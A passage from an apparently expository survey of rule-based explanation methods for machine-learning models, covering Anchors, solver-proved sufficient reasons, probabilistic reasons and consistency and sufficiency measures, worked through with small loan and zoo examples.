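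The proof relies on the fact that a deep tree can divide its inputs very finely. For any thousand applicants whom the anchor covers, some tree puts each of them in a separate tiny box and rejects them all. The boxes are so small that they hardly affect the anchor's precision, and the tree can adjust its other predictions to keep that precision at exactly 0.95. Anchors become informative if their precision is exactly 1, or if we know a limit on the depth of the tree.

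The theorem is correct but easy to overinterpret, because in it we choose the applicants first and then find a tree that rejects them. In practice the model usually exists first. If we then draw covered applicants at random from the distribution used to define precision, each has a 95 per cent chance of approval, and a thousand rejections in a row would be practically impossible. An anchor is therefore good evidence about a random case but much weaker evidence about a particular person, or a group that someone has singled out, and explanations are often for particular people.

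### Anchors that contradict each other

Two anchors with different predictions can conflict by applying to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely, because anchors are precise and because their procedure for picking a set of them favours rules with little overlap. Siala and colleagues repeated the original experiments with four types of model on each of the three data sets, and looked for conflicts among the anchors for all validation cases. They found conflicts in all twelve combinations of model and data set. The table shows what percentage of anchor pairs with different predictions conflict.

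| Model | Rearrest | Loans | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.25 | 1.18 | 3.27 |
| Boosted trees | 0.31 | 2.47 | 4.03 |
| Neural network | 0.52 | 1.07 | 3.61 |
| Logistic regression | 7.81 | 9.38 | 7.86 |

Conflicts between anchors are easy to see at a lower threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, "if I, approve" and "if not D, reject" are both anchors for the loan model. Both apply to the two applicants who have a stable income but not low debt. The model approves the one with a long history, an exception to the second rule, and rejects the other, an exception to the first.

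Every input in an overlap must be an exception to at least one of the two rules, and this limits how large the overlap can be. If both rules have a precision of at least 0.95 on the same population, then

P(both apply) ≤ 0.05 × (coverage of one + coverage of the other)

Two anchors that each cover 10 per cent of people can therefore overlap on at most 1 per cent of people. Conflicts are exceptions that the guarantee allows, so two anchors with a precision of exactly 1 could never conflict on an input that actually occurs.

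Like their results for rule sets, Siala and colleagues' percentages are shares of rule pairs, not of people, so they overstate how often anyone would encounter a conflict. They also included every anchor, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues' second argument was about a selected set. Still, a lender who hands out thousands of anchors would sooner or later give two customers contradictory rules that both apply to a third customer. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend alerting the user when this happens and perhaps raising the threshold.

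Siala and colleagues suggest that more accurate models have fewer conflicts. That fits the rearrest and income data, where logistic regression had the lowest test accuracy and the most conflicts, but not the loan data, where the neural network had the lowest accuracy and the fewest conflicts.

### Anchors for text

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, found that the official Anchors program handles text differently from the method in the 2018 paper. It looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the largest coverage, because coverage takes a lot of computation and requires a collection of similar texts. By default, it also replaces each word outside the rule, with probability 1/2, by a meaningless placeholder instead of a similar word, so many of the altered texts are not sentences anybody would write.

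This means that repeating a word the model needs can remove it from the explanation. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive only if it contains both "very" and "good", and a review contains "good" once and "very" several times. If the anchor is "good" alone, an altered copy is still classified as positive as long as at least one "very" survives. When the review contains "very" four times, the chance of that is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 0.9375, which is too low, so the program adds "very" to the anchor. With five, the chance is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 0.969, and "good" is enough. Lopardo and colleagues confirmed this effect with the official program, apart from some random variation.

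Someone who reads the rule "if 'good' appears, predict positive" would expect a positive result for "The soup was good". But the model classifies it as negative because it doesn't contain "very". The anchor has the required precision on altered copies of the original review but fails on this ordinary new one.

The results are more reassuring for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word. Lopardo and colleagues analysed these classifiers with a standard text encoding that gives rare words more influence. They proved that an idealised version of Anchors, which checks every possible rule, picks words approximately in order of weight times rarity until the rule is precise enough. This version never includes a word that the model ignores, although the official program sometimes does.

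They then tested whether something similar holds for neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers. They replaced a word's weight with the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that word's value. They compared each anchor with the words that ranked highest by gradient times rarity, using the same overlap measure as the stability tests of LORE. The average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.76 for all positive reviews, and between 0.68 and 0.83 for reviews the network was less sure about. When a network is very confident, many different sets of words are enough to keep the prediction, and the program picks one of them more or less at random.

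This is a rare link between anchors and a quantity inside the model. The link is only partial, because a gradient describes how the output responds to small changes, not the steps that produced it.

### Faster searches and rules for language models

Anchors needs many queries, which makes it slow when the black box is a large language model. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, measured an average of 513 seconds to explain one movie-review classification by Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model. Their method reduces this to 59 seconds by reusing rules from earlier explanations. Whenever it explains an input from scratch, it stores an unfinished rule with a precision of about 0.8. For a similar new input, it retrieves that rule, swaps each condition for the closest match in the new text (such as "nice" for "best"), and adds conditions until the precision reaches 0.95.

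The rules were slightly worse, averaging 5.4 conditions instead of 4.3, and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. An input's explanation can now also depend on which inputs the program explained before it. The confidence setting is a more serious concern. Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6 and describe this as the default for Anchors. By their definition, a rule then needs only a 40 per cent chance of having the required precision, compared with 95 per cent in the 2018 paper. Both methods used the same setting, so the speed comparison is fair, but the guarantee behind these rules is very weak.

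Another way to save queries is to go back to a surrogate. *ReasonX*, which takes its rules from a tree, was 10 to 100 times faster than Anchors in its developers' tests, and its rules had higher precision and coverage on average. But Anchors always returns a rule, while *ReasonX* returns none if the tree's confidence for the input is too low. It probably skips the difficult inputs, which would raise its averages. This may also explain why its coverage rose as the developers required more confidence, while Anchors' coverage fell.

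Other researchers have changed what the conditions refer to. Yu and colleagues mention ReX (2025), which handles models that take histories as input, and ConLUX (2024), which replaces raw features with concepts people recognise.

For language models, whole documents are a promising choice of condition. Many chatbots retrieve documents related to a question and add them to the prompt, the text that the model receives. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) proposes rules about which of these documents are present. *RUBEN* (2026) gives the example "if the prompt contains documents 2 and 5, the response is always malicious". A short program or a second language model judges whether a response fits a description such as "malicious". *RUBEN* looks for minimal rules, so it would not report this one if document 2 alone were enough.

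These rules resemble sufficient reasons more than anchors, because they allow no exceptions. Ruling out exceptions is realistic when there are few documents, because five documents have only 32 possible combinations and a program could try them all. But a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so even then we can only say that a rule held every time we tried it. *RUBEN* warns that the rules may change from one run to the next.

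## Rules proved to hold for every input

An anchor's precision is an estimate, because the program tries only a sample of the inputs the rule covers. A program that can read the model's formula can prove that a rule has no exceptions. Such a rule is called a sufficient reason if it has no unnecessary conditions.

### Turning a model into constraints

*Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) illustrates the method with a very small boosted-tree model. In a boosted-tree model, each decision tree contributes a score to one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. This one sorts zoo animals into seven classes and has one tree per class, each with a single test.

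| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.055 | 0.008 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.285 | −0.055 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.184 | −0.055 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.195 | −0.055 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.055 | 0.109 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.311 | −0.054 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.029 | −0.044 |

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) write such models as logical constraints in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* so that they can reason about all possible animals at once. Every yes-or-no feature becomes a variable that is true or false, and every tree's score becomes a number. The amphibian tree becomes two constraints: "if tail, the score is −0.055" and "if no tail, the score is 0.008". A deeper tree needs one constraint for each path from root to leaf, and a class with several trees needs another constraint that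 adds up their scores. A numerical feature such as age becomes several yes-or-no variables, one for each threshold in the trees.

To test a rule, the program adds two more constraints. The input must satisfy the rule's conditions, and some other class must score at least as high as the one the rule predicts. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, then looks for such an input. If it finds one, the input is a counterexample. If it proves there is none, the rule holds for every input. Ignatiev notes that solvers can also write out their proofs for others to check.

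The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this prediction with the rule "if no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, predict reptile". A toad in the same data set meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian because it has neither a tail nor venom. The model does not use two of the features in the anchor, hair and teeth.

### Removing one condition at a time

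The same kind of query can also build a sufficient reason from scratch:

1. Start with all the feature values of the input, which are certainly enough to fix the prediction.
2. Drop one of them and ask the solver whether the prediction can now change.
3. If it can, restore the feature. If it can't, leave the feature out for good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had one test.

Suppose we want to know why the model classifies a bear as a mammal. The program first drops "no feathers". The prediction can't change, because an animal with milk scores 0.311 as a mammal and at most 0.285 as a bird. When the program next drops "milk", the solver finds an animal with feathers and no milk that the model classifies as a bird, so the program restores "milk". It can drop all the other features, so the finished rule is "if milk, predict mammal".

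One pass is enough because dropping features only adds to the inputs the solver can search. If the prediction can change without "milk", it can still change after the program drops other features, so the program doesn't need to test "milk" again. Marques-Silva points out that the program therefore needs only one query per feature instead of a check of every possible subset.

The rule for the pit viper is longer: "if tail, backbone, no feathers, no milk, no fins and no legs, predict reptile". Under these six conditions, every other class scores −0.054 or less, and reptile scores −0.044 even without venom, so the rule has no exceptions. Yet it leaves out venom, the only feature that the reptile tree tests. A second sufficient reason replaces the tail with venom, because a venomous animal scores 0.029 as a reptile and at most 0.008 as an amphibian.

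### The order of deletion decides the answer

The loan model, which approves anyone with at least two of stable income (I), low debt (D) and long credit history (H), gives the program a similar choice. If an applicant has all three and the program tests I first, it can drop I, because D and H are enough for approval. It then has to keep both D and H, since neither is enough alone, so the explanation is "D and H". If it tests D first, the explanation is "I and H", and if it tests H first, "I and D". The program drops whichever feature it tests first, so the applicant could get a different reason just because the programmer had sorted the columns differently.

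All three reasons here have the same length, but reasons can differ in length. The algorithm guarantees that no condition in its result is superfluous, but a shorter reason made of other features may exist. Finding the shortest reason is a harder problem.

A program can also list all the reasons, for example by using contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that could change the prediction if their values varied. The applicant with I and D but no H has two, I alone and D alone, because losing either would lead to a rejection. Her only sufficient reason, "I and D", contains a feature from each. Marques-Silva describes a general pattern in which every sufficient reason is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. A feature that appears in no sufficient reason therefore appears in no contrastive explanation. For the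 applicant with all three features, a full list would show that each feature matters and none is indispensable, which readers can't learn from any single reason.

### Testing anchors for exceptions

Ignatiev and colleagues used the solver to check anchors for boosted trees on five data sets. Each model had 50 trees per class, and they checked an anchor for every distinct record. They called an anchor incorrect if any possible input was an exception to it, redundant if it had no exceptions but contained an unnecessary condition, and correct otherwise. The last two columns give the average number of conditions in the anchors and in the sufficient reasons that the deletion algorithm found.

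| Data | Incorrect | Redundant | Correct | Conditions per anchor | Conditions per sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Rearrest | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Anchors rarely include unnecessary conditions, but on four of the five data sets they usually omit a feature that could change the prediction. The program can repair such an anchor by running the deletion algorithm and testing the features outside the anchor first. This order gives the anchor's own conditions the best chance of staying, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change.

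In this table, an anchor counts as incorrect whether it has one exception in a million or is wrong half the time. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues therefore measured how common the exceptions are in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019). They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all either −1 or 1, because logical formulas can describe these networks exactly. For each anchor, a program estimated how many possible inputs satisfy it and how many of those get the predicted class. Dividing the second number by the first gives the anchor's precision when every possible input counts equally.

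They did this for 300 anchors on each of three data sets, first with all possible inputs and then with a neighbourhood of the explained input. The neighbourhood contained the inputs that satisfy the anchor and differ from the original in at most half of the remaining features. Ignatiev's later paper gives the averages:

| Data | Precision according to Anchors | Precision over all inputs | Precision in the neighbourhood |
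|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Loans | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Rearrest | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The counts are approximate. The method's formal guarantee allows a count to be off by 80 per cent, but Narodytska and colleagues report errors closer to 4 per cent in practice. Errors of that size are too small to explain the gaps for income and rearrest.

### Does an exception refute an anchor?

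Ribeiro and colleagues claimed only that their rules have high precision on altered inputs that the program builds from real records. The solver searches a much larger space, which includes impossible inputs such as a husband who has never married, so one exception among such inputs doesn't contradict their claim.

This reply is also an objection to the counts, because they give every combination of features the same weight. The precision of the loan rule "if I, approve" was 0.75 or 0.99 depending on how common the other two features were. So someone who claims 0.99 and someone who counts 0.75, as happened with the rearrest data, can both be right. Restricting the count to a neighbourhood doesn't solve this, since it still weights unusual and ordinary inputs equally. Ignatiev acknowledges that the negative results assume an explanation should hold over the entire input space. On real cases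 from the same three data sets, anchors for other models almost always met their 95 per cent target on average.

The tests show that an anchor isn't a sufficient reason, but not that Anchors miscalculates precision. The distinction matters because Ribeiro and colleagues introduced anchors as rules under which changes to the other features "do not matter", and Marques-Silva takes that claim literally. On the income data, such changes could reverse the prediction for four anchors in five, but on the loan data, 97 per cent of the anchors passed even the strictest test. The reply about impossible inputs doesn't apply to the toad, which is a real animal.

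Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tested the reply by excluding inputs that look impossible. Their program searched the training data for rules about the features that held without exception, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". On unseen data, these rules were over 99 per cent accurate on average. The solver then ignored any counterexample that broke one of these rules. The table shows the percentage of anchors without exceptions, averaged over 62 data sets (different versions of 24 originals).

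| Model | All inputs | Only inputs that fit the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rule lists | 24.0 | 73.9 |
| Boosted trees | 13.9 | 73.0 |
| Binarized neural networks | 6.6 | 70.1 |

Most of the anchors that failed the original test failed only because of inputs that probably never occur. More than a quarter still had exceptions, but some of these may be unrealistic in ways the rules don't capture, and the rest may fall within the 5 per cent error that anchors allow.

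### Shorter reasons, and a strange one

Excluding impossible inputs also shortens sufficient reasons, because they no longer need conditions to rule those inputs out. For models trained on the income data, the average length of the shortest reasons fell from 7.5 conditions to 3.7 for rule lists and from 7.5 to 3.0 for binarized networks.

The drawback is that a reason now depends on the population as well as the model. Yu and colleagues give an example with a classifier that works exactly like the loan model. Suppose that everyone without a long credit history has a stable income and low debt, perhaps because the lender turns away other newcomers before they can apply. For an applicant with I and D but no H, "no long history" is then a sufficient reason for approval. This reason holds for every applicant who can exist, but it suggests that a short history helps, even though the model counts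 it against the applicant. Yu and colleagues' program can list the background rules behind each explanation, so a careful reader could at least see where this one came from.

### What a proof costs

Anchors needs only the model's outputs, but a solver needs the model itself. A bank can therefore prove that a rule holds for its own model, but a rejected applicant or an outside investigator can't unless the bank gives them the model. They could fit a surrogate and prove the rule for that, but the guarantee may not hold for the original.

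The computation is usually manageable for models of moderate size, such as boosted trees and small binarized networks, although each query can be very hard in the worst case, as with rule lists. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the solver took 0.2 seconds on average to find a sufficient reason for a binarized network's prediction, while Anchors took 11 seconds to find its rule. On the harder German credit data, Ignatiev and colleagues' program needed about 8 seconds to repair an anchor and about a minute to find the shortest possible reason.

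For some models, the deletion algorithm needs only simple arithmetic, not a solver. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) explains a model that classifies documents by adding up weights for their words and the words of linked documents. To check whether the prediction can change, the program gives each word outside the explanation the value that counts most against the predicted class, then adds up the result.

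Length is harder to overcome, because a faster computer doesn't make a reason shorter. A sufficient reason for a German credit decision has nine conditions on average. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting variables at once. Each condition is needed to exclude every exception, so the length isn't a flaw in the method, but a reader may prefer two conditions that are nearly always enough.

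### Reasons that allow exceptions

Koriche and colleagues give the example of an approved loan applicant whose sufficient reason has six conditions, including citizenship, the age of her account and time in employment. Her income and her debt ratio alone might fix the decision for 98 per cent of the applicants who share them. A probabilistic sufficient reason is a set of features like this one. Formally, for a model f, an input x and a limit of k features, we look for the set S that minimises

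P(f(z) ≠ f(x) | z agrees with x on S), with S containing at most k features

Alternatively, we can fix the permitted error and look for the smallest S. The probability of error is one minus the precision of the corresponding rule, so an anchor is also a probabilistic reason, though not necessarily a short one.

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) notes that probabilistic reasons can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest strict ones. For example, a lender might check 100 yes-or-no features and approve anyone who has at least 30. For an applicant with all 100, every strict reason has 30 conditions. But if each feature is as likely to be present as absent, over 99.9 per cent of all applicants have at least 30, so a probabilistic reason needs no conditions at all and therefore tells the applicant nothing.

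Allowing exceptions also breaks the deletion algorithm. Suppose we explain the approval of the loan applicant with I and D but no H, and accept a precision of at least 0.7, with all eight applicants equally likely. The program first tries to drop I, but "D and not H" has a precision of only 0.5, so it restores I. It restores D for the same reason. Then it drops "not H" and returns "I and D", even though "D" alone has a sufficient precision of 0.75. Dropping "not H" made I removable, but the program had already tested I. With strict reasons, dropping one condition can never make another removable.

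The problem is also harder because the program has to count exceptions instead of finding just one. Deciding whether a reason of a given size and precision exists is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, according to results that Koriche and colleagues survey. It is harder still for neural networks, where no efficient method can guarantee finding one reasonably close to the smallest size unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

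Koriche and colleagues' way round this is to replace the rule with a weighted sum of at most k features that exactly reproduces the model's output for x. Such a sum is easier to fit, and its ordinary fitting error limits how often the explanation fails:

explanation error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fitting error

The setting σ controls how closely the altered inputs cluster around the explained input x. With four features, the multiplier is 16 if all inputs are equally likely (σ = 0) but only about 1.2 if σ is 3. The guarantee is therefore useful near x but becomes weak farther away.

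Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look for one set of features that works well on average, instead of explaining each individual separately. They measure how often two random inputs that agree on those features get the same class. In the loan model this figure is 0.5 for no features, 0.625 for I and 0.75 for I and D. The average is easier to optimise than the individual case. Their algorithm needs only the black box's answers and, with high probability, finds a set whose score is as close to the best as the user asks, although its running time rises steeply with the size of the set. It assumes that features are independent, which income and debt usually aren't. A good average also doesn't explain the result of the applicant with I but not D, which still depends entirely on her credit history.

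### Neural networks

Larger neural networks have been the main obstacle to proved explanations. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports that explanations took hours with a solver for purely true-or-false formulas, so the researchers tried one that also handles arithmetic. Images add to the difficulty because the deletion algorithm needs one query per pixel. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) tested this on images of handwritten digits from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, which take 100 to 2,500 queries.

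Researchers make the task manageable by proving a weaker claim. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) lets each pixel outside the explanation change by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, where pixel values normally run from 0 to 1. The proof therefore covers only slightly altered copies of the original picture, so a rule proved for one handwritten 7 may not hold for another.

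FAME also saves time by removing many pixels at once. It calculates a cautious upper limit on how much each pixel could help a rival class, and drops a group only if the combined limits are too small to overturn the prediction. Testing the pixels separately and then dropping all those that passed wouldn't be safe. The loan applicant with all three features, for example, can lose any one of them and still get approval, but not two. Because the limits are cautious, FAME may keep pixels that it could have dropped, so an exact solver can check the remaining ones afterwards. The table compares FAME plus the solver with VeriX+, the leading earlier method, on its own.

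| Network | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds | With FAME: pixels | With FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 | 224 | 14 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 | 114 | 34 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 | 333 | 9 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 | 322 | 138 |

Boumazouza and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but the explanations for one of the four networks got longer. Their method also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, although its limits become looser as networks get deeper. The bigger problem is that nobody can read a rule with 114 conditions on single pixels, though a person can look at those pixels as a highlighted region of the picture.

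Other recent work makes similar compromises. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) speeds up the standard calculation as much as tenfold for small networks. For larger ones, it uses a weaker definition that allows for some pixels whose status the solver can't settle. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) instead restricts the model to one that adds up the outputs of separate small networks, one for each feature. A program can analyse each network with little computation and then needs far fewer queries to find a reason. According to the paper, the underlying proof techniques don't yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

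## Measuring whether a rule matches the model's behaviour

A solver can prove that a rule has no exceptions only if it has the model's formula. Without the formula, we have to compare the rule with the model's predictions on a sample of cases. This measures behavioural faithfulness, and the result depends heavily on which cases we use and how we interpret the rule.

### Consistency and sufficiency

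Dasgupta and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a good explanation. Consistency requires that inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. Sufficiency requires that all inputs that satisfy an explanation get the same prediction, including those given a different explanation. Suppose a program classifies a photo as savannah because it "contains a zebra". Consistency requires the program to predict savannah for every photo given that explanation, while sufficiency requires that prediction for every photo that contains a zebra.

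Let e(x) be the explanation that input x receives, and let z be a random case from the population in which people will use the explanations. Then

consistency(x) = P(f(z) = f(x) | e(z) = e(x))

sufficiency(x) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies e(x))

Averaging over all x gives a score for the explanation method as a whole.

The loan model approves anyone with at least two of stable income (I), low debt (D) and long credit history (H). Three digits show whether an applicant has I, D and H, in that order, so 110 has I and D but not H. Suppose all eight possible applicants are equally likely and a lender explains its decisions as follows:

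| Applicants | Decision | Explanation | Who satisfies it | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 101, 111 | approve | I | 4 applicants, 3 approved | 1 | 0.75 |
| 000, 010, 001 | reject | not I | 4 applicants, 3 rejected | 1 | 0.75 |
| 100 | reject | not D and not H | 2 applicants, both rejected | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | approve | D and H | 2 applicants, both approved | 1 | 1 |

Consistency is 1, because applicants with the same explanation always get the same decision. The average sufficiency is (6 × 0.75 + 2 × 1) / 8, or 0.8125. Applicant 100 has a stable income, which is the explanation given for approving three other applicants, but the model rejects her.

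A rule's sufficiency at x is its precision, so the sufficiency of the Anchors method is the average precision of its anchors. This holds only if sufficiency and precision use the same distribution of inputs.

Consistency is a weak test of rules. It measures how well someone could guess the model's prediction from the explanation alone. If consistency is 0.9, the best possible guesser would be right between 90 and 95 per cent of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues count only a rule's conditions as the explanation. If they also included the "then" part, which states the prediction, consistency would always be 1. SHAP has perfect consistency for a similar reason. Its contributions add up to the model's output minus a constant, so anyone who has them can work out the prediction.

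When the explanation is a path in a surrogate tree, the two measures are equal, because everyone who satisfies a path also receives it as an explanation. But they are not the same as fidelity. The surrogate "approve if I, otherwise reject" has a fidelity of 0.75 on the loan model. Three of the four applicants with a stable income are approved, so each of those three has a sufficiency of 0.75, while the rejected applicant has a sufficiency of 0.25. The average is 0.625, and it is the same for applicants without a stable income, so the surrogate's overall sufficiency is 0.625. A sufficiency reported in one paper is therefore not comparable with a fidelity reported in another.

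### Scores on real data

The gap between consistency and sufficiency also appears in census data. Dasgupta and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model predicted that a 38-year-old farm worker does not. With a precision threshold of 0.5, the anchor explaining this prediction had a single condition, an education no higher than high school. In the test data, 2,364 people received this explanation and the model made the same prediction for all of them, so the anchor's consistency was 1. But 7,438 people met the condition, and the model predicted a high income for 389 of them, so its sufficiency was 0.95.

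When the threshold was raised to 0.95, the rule also required no capital gains and a low survey weight (a number used to scale a sample up to the population). Sufficiency rose to 0.98, but the rule now applied to only 1,690 people. The farm worker would probably have learned more from the shorter rule.

Another experiment compared four ways of highlighting words to explain a simple movie review classifier, which adds up a weight for each word. The scores are averages over samples of 1,000 reviews.

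| Highlighted words | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| The words in the anchor | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both true values in the last row are 1, because the full text of a review determines the prediction. The reported scores are 0 because the researchers could check an explanation only if it applied to at least one other review in the sample, and they counted the rest as failures. This also lowers the other scores by an unknown amount, so the 0.61 for Anchors doesn't mean that its rules were wrong 39 per cent of the time.

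The same problem affected decision trees that served as their own explanations, even though both measures are 1 by definition for such trees. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, it took 4,300 records for the estimate to reach even 0.9. SHAP's estimated consistency on the census data was 0.02 because almost no two people had exactly the same contributions. Rounding the contributions coarsely raised it to 0.95. A low score may therefore mean only that the sample was too small for the number of different explanations.

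Sometimes no sample is large enough to measure sufficiency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explanation methods can give identical explanations on every finite sample even though one has a sufficiency of 1 and the other 0.5. This can happen when every input gets its own explanation, because the sample then never contains a second case with the same explanation to check it against.

### Which inputs count

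The precision of a rule depends on how common each feature is and which features occur together. Suppose each feature of the loan model is present in half of all applicants. If the features are independent, the rule "if D, approve" has a precision of 0.75. If low debt and a long history always occur together, its precision is 1, because everyone with D also has H. If they never occur together, approval for applicants with D depends on income alone, and the precision is 0.5.

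Anchors would give about 0.75 in all three situations. It tests the rule on tabular data by keeping D fixed and copying the other features from a random real applicant, which breaks any link between D and H.

| How D and H are related | Precision on real applicants | Precision on altered applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always coincide | 1 | 0.75 |
| Never coincide | 0.5 | 0.75 |

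Anchors would therefore reject a rule that never fails in practice (second row) at a threshold of 0.95, and accept one that is no better than a coin toss (third row) at a threshold of 0.7.

Both columns are correct. In *MAnchors*, Yu and colleagues define precision on altered inputs near the one being explained, while Dasgupta and colleagues define it on the cases that arise in practice. An applicant who wants to know what will happen to people like her needs the figure for real applicants. A developer who wants to know what the model does with D will find the figure for altered applicants more useful. If D and H always occur together in real data, "if D, approve" and "if H, approve" both have perfect precision on that data, and only an artificial applicant with one feature but not the other can show that the model uses both.

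A model may respond erratically to artificial inputs unlike anything in its training data, so a rule may look unreliable, or reliable, because of cases that nobody will ever submit. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the meaningless sentences the Anchors program produces can fool a text classifier. Similarly, for images, the program pastes parts of one picture onto another. *GANchors* (2019) points out that the result is usually an outlier even if both pictures are ordinary, and proposes using a generative network, which learns to produce new pictures that resemble the training data. The precision then also depends on the generator. If it never produces a zebra on a beach, the test cannot reveal that the model gets such pictures wrong.

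Even if we test a rule only on real cases, the result can depend on which population they come from. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a program that recognises animals. Its explanations could safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

They also split the census test data into two populations, one with about 90 per cent low earners and one that was almost balanced. Of four explanation methods, Anchors had the highest consistency in the first population (0.93) and SHAP, after rounding, had the highest in the second (0.89). SHAP's score is more impressive, even though it is lower, because the second population has a lower baseline. If the model's predictions were split in the same proportions as the incomes, a useless explanation that is identical for everyone would have a consistency of 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, in the first population and 0.5 in the second.

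### What an imperfect anchor rules out

Even if we know an anchor's precision exactly, we might not be able to draw any certain conclusion from it about other inputs, as shown by the theorem from Günther and colleagues in the section on anchors.

Their test of whether an explanation is informative compares what a person knows before and after receiving it. She starts with a set of models that she considers possible, such as all decision trees. The prediction for x leaves only the models that make that prediction, and the explanation narrows these down to the ones it fits. She then considers a random sample of n other inputs and all the ways in which the remaining models could classify them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that it eliminates at least one of these ways, or in symbols, if

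P(F_explain restricted to S is smaller than F_predict restricted to S) > 0

Here S is the sample, F_predict is the set of models that fit the prediction, and F_explain is the set of those that also fit the explanation. An explanation that merely repeats the prediction fails this test, although it is perfectly faithful. An anchor always eliminates the models for which the rule has a different precision, but it can still fail the test because the remaining models may be able to classify the sample in every possible way.

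Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The model approves an applicant who earns 50, and the lender tells her that the rule "approve everybody" has a precision of exactly 0.95. If she also knows that the model is a tree with a single test, she can deduce that the rejected 5 per cent are either all at the bottom of the range or all at the top, so the model must approve everyone who earns between 5 and 95.

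If the tree can have any depth, she can deduce nothing for certain about anyone else. For any thousand incomes other than 50, and any choice of which ones to reject, some tree makes those predictions and still fits the anchor. It puts each income to be rejected in its own interval of width 0.001. These intervals cover at most 1 per cent of applicants, so the tree can reject everyone in them, reject people elsewhere until the total is exactly 5 per cent, and approve everyone else.

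The example also shows why a precision of exactly 1 or a known limit on depth makes an anchor informative. With a precision of 1, the tree has no rejections to distribute. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so classifying a large enough sample can use up all of them, leaving none to adjust the rule's precision. In practice the limit would have to be low, because rejecting a thousand separate incomes takes about 2,000 leaves and a tree only 11 tests deep can have 2,048.

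More explanations don't help. Günther and colleagues extend the result to any finite number of anchors, as long as the anchors don't overlap.

### Does 95 per cent still count for something?

As noted in the section on anchors, an imperfect anchor is still good evidence about people drawn at random from those it covers. Günther and colleagues leave such high-probability reasoning to future research, but the case of a single anchor is fairly simple. If we draw 100 of these people, a model that fits the anchor has only about a 1 per cent chance of rejecting more than ten. Without the anchor, a model that approves x could reject all 100. The theorem ignores these probabilities, so a precision of 0.999999 counts as uninformative and a precision of 1 as informative, although we could not distinguish the two with any realistic number of samples.

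A rule that matches the model for 95 per cent of the people it covers may be less accurate for particular groups. If a group makes up a share s of the covered people, up to 0.05/s of its members may be exceptions, so a group that makes up a fifth of them could have an error rate of up to 25 per cent. The 95 per cent figure also doesn't apply when an applicant asks what would happen if she paid off her debt, because she is not asking about a random person.

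The theorem also assumes continuous features, so that any exact input has probability zero. With yes-or-no features, an imperfect anchor can be informative. If we know that "if I, approve" has a precision of exactly 0.75 on eight equally likely applicants, we know that the model rejects exactly one of the four applicants with a stable income. Once we see it approve three of them, we know it rejects the fourth. But we can only reason this way with data on much of the covered population. If an anchor with a precision of 0.95 covers a million equally likely inputs, we would need to see 50,000 different exceptions to be certain that the rest fit the rule.

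Günther and colleagues still accept anchors as a heuristic for finding bugs or exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest adding information to the explanation, such as a limit on the model's complexity.

### Checking explanations from outside

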